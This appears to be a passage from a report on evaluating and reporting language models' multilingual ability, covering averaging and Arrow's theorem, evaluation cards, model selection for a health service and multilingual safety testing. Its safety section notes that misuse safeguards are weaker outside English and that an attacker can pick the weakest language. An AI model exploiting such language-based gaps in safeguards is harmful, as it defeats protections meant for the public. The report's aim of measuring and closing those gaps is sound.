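The theorem applies to rules that use only rankings, whereas an average also uses the size of the differences, so the theorem doesn't rule out all averages. The plain mean of the five columns breaks the second condition as stated, since a wider gap on one test can change the order of two models even if every test still ranks them the same way. But it meets the other two conditions, and the order of Claude and GPT-5.4 depends only on their own scores, so adding or removing Qwen can't change it. Using the mean requires judging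 that one chrF++ point is worth as much as one percentage point of working code. If testers refuse to compare the units at all, the problem returns. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds when each voter's scores have meaningful differences but no common unit with anyone else's. Rescaling by the highest and lowest scores doesn't avoid this, which is why removing Qwen could reverse the order of the top two models.

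Arrow showed that any such rule must fail for some set of rankings, but the actual rankings may not be among them. The theorem doesn't imply that tests usually conflict, and if all the tests rank the models in nearly the same order, a circle is unlikely. Nor does it rule out a best model for a particular user. A user who knows that Hindi matters twice as much as Tamil can weight the scores that way.

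### When every average agrees

Dominance removes the need to choose weights. The difference between the weighted averages of models A and B is

H(A) − H(B) = Σ w(s) · (y(A, s) − y(B, s)),

where s runs over the slices. If A dominates B, no term in the sum is negative, so B can't come out ahead. The same holds for the rescaled mean, the geometric mean and the average rank. In the George Mason table, GPT-5.4 and Claude stay above Llama under all of them.

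When each of two models leads on some slice of a test, a tester can put either one first by giving nearly all the weight to a slice where it leads, though the weights needed may be absurd. Gemini 3 Flash leads or ties in every chain of Lost in Translation, so it comes first or joint first under any weighting of the chains. By type of text, it trails Qwen3.5 only on science and technology abstracts, by 2.5 points, and leads it by at least 6.3 points on every other type. A tester would have to give those 20 abstracts at least 72% of the weight to put Qwen first, so Gemini leads that comparison under any reasonable average.

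### The case for a single score

Artificial Analysis concedes that its index may not apply directly to every use, but considers it more useful for comparing language models than any other metric. The best argument for a single number is that models in general differ mostly in overall strength, as the factor analysis studies found, and an average estimates that strength fairly well.

A single average can be enough to rule out weak models. In Lost in Translation, Gemini 3 Flash averages 86.7% over the eight chains, Qwen3.5 397B 71.3%, Gemma 3 27B 47.1% and Qwen3-30B 20.2%. Each of these models beats the next in all eight chains, so no weighting of the chains could reverse their order. Someone with a list of twenty candidates could therefore safely use the average to discard most of the weak ones. Exceptions are occasional and small. Nemotron-3-Nano, which averages 5.2%, beat Gemma 4 in the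 South American chain by one text out of 200.

Averages are also useful for tracking progress. Qwen's thinking models rose from 53.2% to 71.3% between Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5 397B, Google's Gemma from 47.1% to 71.9% between its third and fourth generations, and Z.ai's thinking models from 59.2% to 68.4% between GLM-4.7 and GLM-5. In all three cases, the newer model did better in every chain, so the higher average reflects a general improvement. But the average is a poor guide to how much any one region gained. Qwen's average rose by 18 points, but its pass rate rose by 6 points in the Central European chain and 40.5 in the African one.

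An average is also more precise than the scores it combines. Qwen3.5's score on a single type of text has a standard error of 2.0 to 3.7 points, compared with 1.0 for the average across all eight types. A real improvement of three points would be hard to detect on any one type but fairly clear in the average.

Separate results for each language are expensive to produce. Artificial Analysis spent $8,708 running the ten tests of its earlier index on Claude Opus 5.5. At the same price, repeating them in 14 more languages would cost about $122,000, before paying anyone to translate or check the tests. The cost would probably be higher, because the same text takes more tokens in many languages than in English.

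## How should multilingual ability be reported and used?

The most useful report of a model's multilingual ability is a table of scores by language and task family, with the number of test items behind each score. An average can go beside the table if the tester publishes the weights used to calculate it. Most readers need only a few rows. A clinic that writes to patients in Tigrinya, for example, can ignore the scores for Spanish and for coding.

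### Alternatives to a headline score

Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 397B have nearly the same average pass rate in Lost in Translation. The table summarises their pass rates in several other ways.

| Format | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5 397B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight chains | 71.9 | 71.3 |
| High-resource chains | 89.0 | 89.5 |
| Medium-resource chains | 81.3 | 82.0 |
| Low-resource chains | 32.0 | 28.0 |
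| Worst chain | 4.0 | 15.0 |
| Chains with a pass rate of at least 60% | 7 | 6 |
| Chains with a pass rate of at least 75% | 5 | 6 |
| Chains with a pass rate of at least 90% | 4 | 2 |

Grouping languages by resource level barely separates Qwen and Gemma. Their medium-resource averages differ by less than a point because Qwen's large lead in Northern Europe offsets Gemma's leads in South and Southeast Asia. These regional differences appear only in the full table of chains.

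A full table is the most expensive format. *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (Pomerenke, Nothnagel and Ostermann, 2025) describes a public dashboard that covers up to 200 languages and tasks such as translation, exam questions and mathematics. To limit the cost, its developers test each model on only ten items per task and language. If a model gets half of them right, its score has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so a single cell can distinguish two models only if one is far better. Averaging over 200 languages reduces the standard error to about one point if the items are independent.

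Reporting results by resource class requires testing fewer languages and shows how much worse a model does in languages with less data. But the results depend on which languages represent each class. *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks* uses machine translation to extend four tests to 198 languages, and finds that the usual choice of languages tends to make models look better in low-resource languages than they are.

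A tester can also report the score of the worst-served group. Choudhury and Deshpande (2021), in *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, recommend choosing the model whose lowest score is highest, a rule they take from the philosopher John Rawls. One of their arguments applies even to a buyer who is unconcerned with fairness. If nobody knows how much weight each language should get, a cautious buyer can judge each model by the weights that give it the lowest overall score. Those weights put everything on the model's weakest language, so the buyer compares minimum scores. In the table above, this rule favours Qwen.

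The rule ignores every score except the lowest, so one faulty test can decide the result. For almost any system in the WMT25 human evaluation, the lowest score would come from the Maasai test, which is unreliable. It can also be hard to tell which language is worst served. In *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (2025), which used speeches from the European Parliament, raw word-overlap scores pointed to Estonian, but ranking the source languages separately for each target language pointed to Lithuanian.

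Counting the languages above a threshold gives a figure that is easy to understand, but the choice of threshold can change which model ranks higher. Gemma is ahead of Qwen at 60%, behind at 75% and ahead again at 90%. User behaviour might suggest where to set the threshold. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) reports that people rarely used a language with AI until models averaged about 65 in it on MMLU-ProX, a set of exam questions. But languages with high scores also tend to have more speakers online, so 65 may not be the point at which a model becomes useful. A single threshold also requires scores to mean the same thing in every language, and COMET scores, for example, do not.

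An average with published weights costs almost nothing once the scores exist. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, weight each language by

n(l)^τ / Σ n(k)^τ,

where n(l) is the number of speakers of language l and the sum runs over all languages. With τ = 1, every speaker counts equally, and with τ = 0, every language does. Suppose one language has 100 million speakers and another has 1 million. The larger one gets 99% of the weight at τ = 1, 86% at τ = 0.4 and 50% at τ = 0.

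The choice of τ changes which languages look most urgent. Blasi and colleagues found that counting speakers favours work on Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, while counting languages favours small ones such as Itelmen and Warlpiri. Languages like Amharic and Yoruba, which have many speakers and poor technology, fall in between. *GlobalBench* (2023) uses τ = 0.4 to rank 6,671 languages by how under-served they are. A reader who disagrees can recalculate the average with another value, but the result still won't show which languages a particular model is strong in.

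### Language lists, evaluation cards and refusals

Mukherjee and colleagues want developers to publish a list of supported languages for each version of a model. They also want an evaluation card for each language, with results for both quality and safety. They would separate the languages a model lists when asked, the ones it lists consistently, and the ones in which it can do a given task. Their paper has no template for a card. One for Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya, might look like this, with invented figures:

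| Entry | Result |
|---|---|
| Version and date | 3.1, tested in May 2026 |
| Questions about an Oromo text | 82% correct (400 items, ±4) |
| Translation from English | 61% usable without changes (300 texts, ±6) |
| Short replies | 48% natural, according to native speakers (300 replies, ±6) |
| Harmful requests declined | 88% (250 requests, ±4), compared with 97% in English |
| Policy | Answers questions about Oromo texts, but declines to write medical advice in Oromo and suggests an interpreter |

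The last row is an example of refusing where support is inadequate. Mukherjee and colleagues want a model to decline openly instead of giving a confident but poor answer, and then to offer an alternative, such as a language it handles better or a person who can help. They recognise that some refusals may have to depend on the task, since a model can understand a language it writes badly.

Refusals should be based on test results, because models' own claims about which languages they support are unreliable. A mistaken refusal does most harm to people who have no other tool in their language. A warning about quality may be better than a refusal for a casual message, but a wrong dose in a medical instruction could injure someone. Mukherjee and colleagues give no rule for weighing these harms, but they ask developers to explain their decisions.

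### Better tests

Reliable reporting depends on good tests, and *Déjà Vu* (Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues, 2025) recommends several practices that are common in machine translation research but rarer in tests of language models.

Some researchers prefer to evaluate models with prompts that people wrote in the target language. In one experiment, they translated such prompts into another language and back, then had GPT-4o compare the answers of two small models, Aya Expanse 8B and Gemma 2 9B. With the original prompts, Aya's win rate was 18 percentage points higher than Gemma's. With the translated prompts, its lead grew to between 20 and 32 points, and was largest when a bigger Aya model did the translating.

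They also want significance tests for every language. When they compared Aya with Qwen2.5 7B, a few Hebrew prompts were enough to show a reliable difference, but 300 Chinese prompts were not. In the four languages where they broke down the results by type of prompt, Qwen did better on long prompts and on mathematics and puzzles, which the overall win rate hid.

Testers should also publish their exact prompts, settings and model outputs, as Kreutzer and colleagues recommend. One setting, the temperature, controls how randomly a model chooses its words. In Portuguese, Qwen beat Aya by 15.2 points at a temperature of 0.75 and lost by 19.0 at 1.0. Kreutzer and colleagues used 1.0 for their main comparison. Although some of them work at Cohere, which makes Aya, they report in an appendix that that setting inflated Aya's results.

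LLM judges need to be checked separately in each language. Kreutzer and colleagues compared four judges with users' votes in 18 languages. GPT-4o and Command A each agreed most with users in six languages, GPT-4 Turbo in five and Aya Expanse 32B in one. The judge with the highest average agreement reached only 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, though users' votes are also noisy.

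Their advice on averages is harder to apply. They recommend accounting for which languages each model supports, so that a model isn't penalised for a language its developer never claimed it supports. But if each model's average covers only its supported languages, a developer can raise that average by claiming support for fewer. Publishing results for unsupported languages separately would avoid this.

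### HELM Arabic

*HELM Arabic*, by Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, is an example of open reporting for one language. The leaderboard, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models and the company Arabic.AI, gives separate scores for seven benchmarks. Anyone can read every request and response, or rerun the tests with free software.

This openness makes mistakes easier to find and correct. A bug had removed the passages that some questions in two of the benchmarks referred to. In June 2026, the team published a correction and a new version of the leaderboard, and some scores changed slightly. The old version is still online for comparison.

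Arabic.AI's own model, LLM-X, has the highest average and leads on six of the seven benchmarks. Outsiders can check its answers, but that doesn't rule out bias in the choice of tests. The team also turned thinking mode off and excluded models that can't run without it, so the leaderboard doesn't show the best that current models can do in Arabic.

The same team's *HELM Arabic Enterprise* (2026) shows why separate scores matter even within one language. LLM-X leads again, with an average of 0.826 over six business tasks. On questions about United Arab Emirates law, the best score was 0.99 when the prompt included the relevant statute and 0.495 when it didn't. A law firm that saw only the average could easily trust the model to answer without the statute.

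### Choosing a model for a health service

Suppose a British health service wants to translate letters from English into Tigrinya and Oromo, and to answer patients' short messages in both languages. It needs to test models on translation into each language and on replies in each language. Models' scores on code and exam questions are irrelevant to these tasks.

The service should set its minimum scores before seeing any results. It might require that bilingual staff find at least 85% of the texts usable without changes, and that none of 300 texts per slice contains a dangerous error, such as a wrong dose. A model that made dangerous errors in 1% of its texts would have a 5% chance of producing 300 texts without one. A service that can't accept a risk close to 1% needs a larger sample or a person to check every text.

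Published results can shorten the list of candidates. The George Mason study has three relevant measures: translation from English, and language retention in resource classes 0 and 1. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite matches or beats Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 3.5 on all three, while Gemini and GPT-5.4 each beat the other on at least one. Gemini's leads over Claude are small enough to be chance, so the service could drop only Llama and Qwen. A real service would need the same figures for current models.

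Specialised translation systems belong on the list too. In 2025, Pomerenke and colleagues found that Google Translate translated better than every general language model they tested. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) describes a system for more than 1,600 languages, whose versions with 1 to 8 billion parameters match or beat a general model with 70 billion. Neither result shows how good either system's Oromo is, and a translation system can't answer a patient's question by itself.

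A small translation test is enough for screening when the gap between models is large. The service could have each candidate translate 100 public sentences into both languages, then score the results with chrF++ and check that they are in the right language. The service can then drop a model that falls far behind, once a bilingual colleague has read a few outputs to check that the problem isn't just formatting. The test isn't enough to approve a model or to choose between models that perform similarly. If a translation of "Do not take this with milk" leaves out the "not", the chrF++ score hardly falls. Translation scores are also more useful for predicting where one model will struggle than for predicting which of two models writes better replies.

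The remaining candidates are then tested on local material, such as old letters and messages with the personal details removed. Three models and four slices of 300 texts make 3,600 texts to check, which takes 60 hours at a minute each. Screening out two models saved 40 hours. The table below shows invented results for the three models, labelled A, B and C. Each cell gives the share of usable texts, followed by the number with dangerous errors.

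| Slice | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into Tigrinya | 97%, 0 | 90%, 0 | 92%, 0 |
| Translation into Oromo | 95%, 0 | 87%, 0 | 71%, 2 |
| Replies in Tigrinya | 96%, 0 | 89%, 0 | 94%, 0 |
| Replies in Oromo | 72%, 9 | 86%, 0 | 58%, 11 |

Model A does at least as well as model C on every slice and better on at least one, so C can be ruled out. A also has the highest average, with 90% of its texts usable compared with 88% for model B, but its Oromo replies are dangerous. Only B meets the minimum on every slice.

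The service could use A for the first three slices and B for replies in Oromo, which gives better results than either model alone but means maintaining two systems. Because B's 86% is only half a standard error above the minimum, bilingual staff should check its Oromo replies before patients receive them, at least until a larger sample shows whether B meets the minimum. If no model had met the minimum, the service should have kept using interpreters for those replies. The service should also repeat the test whenever a developer updates a model.

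### Safety evaluation

Safety results in English don't establish how a model behaves in other languages. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, makes this point in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. Most multilingual safety tests cover only 10 to 20 languages, and tests for these risks are mostly in English.

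The brief cites joint tests by government bodies from several countries, led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, but presents no experiments of its own. The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. Safeguards against deliberate misuse were the weakest, especially outside English. Automated judges also differed considerably from human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. Japanese has plenty of data, so testing only low-resource languages would have missed the disagreement there.

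Averages are particularly misleading for safeguards because someone who wants to misuse a model can choose the language. If a safeguard fails 1% of the time in nine languages and 20% of the time in a tenth, the average failure rate is 2.9%, but that person can use the tenth language, where the rate is 20%. The Frontier Model Forum recommends reporting results by language and type of harm, and by dialect or script where relevant. It also recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, since the product may have filters that work less well in some languages.

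Publishing full results in this area could show people which safeguards to target. The brief recommends publishing methods and aggregate results but keeping sensitive material private. Developers could share the results by language with government testers and publish a less detailed version.

Testing one language at a time may also miss problems that appear when languages mix. Mukherjee and colleagues had seven AI agents, with roles such as doctor and lawyer, work together on exam questions. Accuracy was 75.0% when all the agents used English and 67.5% when they used different languages. The experiment didn't measure safety, and it doesn't show whether accuracy was lower because the agents understood the questions less well or because they cooperated less well.

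### Cost, readability and selective quotation

The cost of a full profile is a serious objection, but not every language needs the same depth of testing. For safety tests, the Frontier Model Forum suggests full coverage of a few high-priority languages, basic coverage of more, and a minimum standard for low-resource ones. The same approach could work for translation and writing tests, as long as the report states how many items each language received. Users can also share the work of testing by publishing their results, although some, such as a health service, may not be able to release their test material.

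Large tables are hard to read on paper, but software can show each reader the relevant part. On Pomerenke and colleagues' dashboard, users can choose a language and see how models rank in it. The team asked for feedback from four people, one each from industry, a smaller business, the public sector and a non-governmental organisation. These respondents liked the dashboard's simplicity but objected that academic tests may not predict how well a model works in practice. Four people are too few to show that the design works for most readers, and their objection applies equally to a headline score.

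Selective quotation is harder to prevent. A profile with 200 languages and five tasks has 1,000 scores per model. If two models differed only by chance, each would lead on about 500, and both developers could advertise hundreds of wins. RWS did something similar when it publicised one model's first place in Fijian grammar. Developers can also choose a flattering average, as the George Mason scores show. A full public table at least lets readers look up the results that an advertisement leaves out. Testers can make selective quotation harder by naming the main comparisons in advance and marking which differences are larger than chance would explain.
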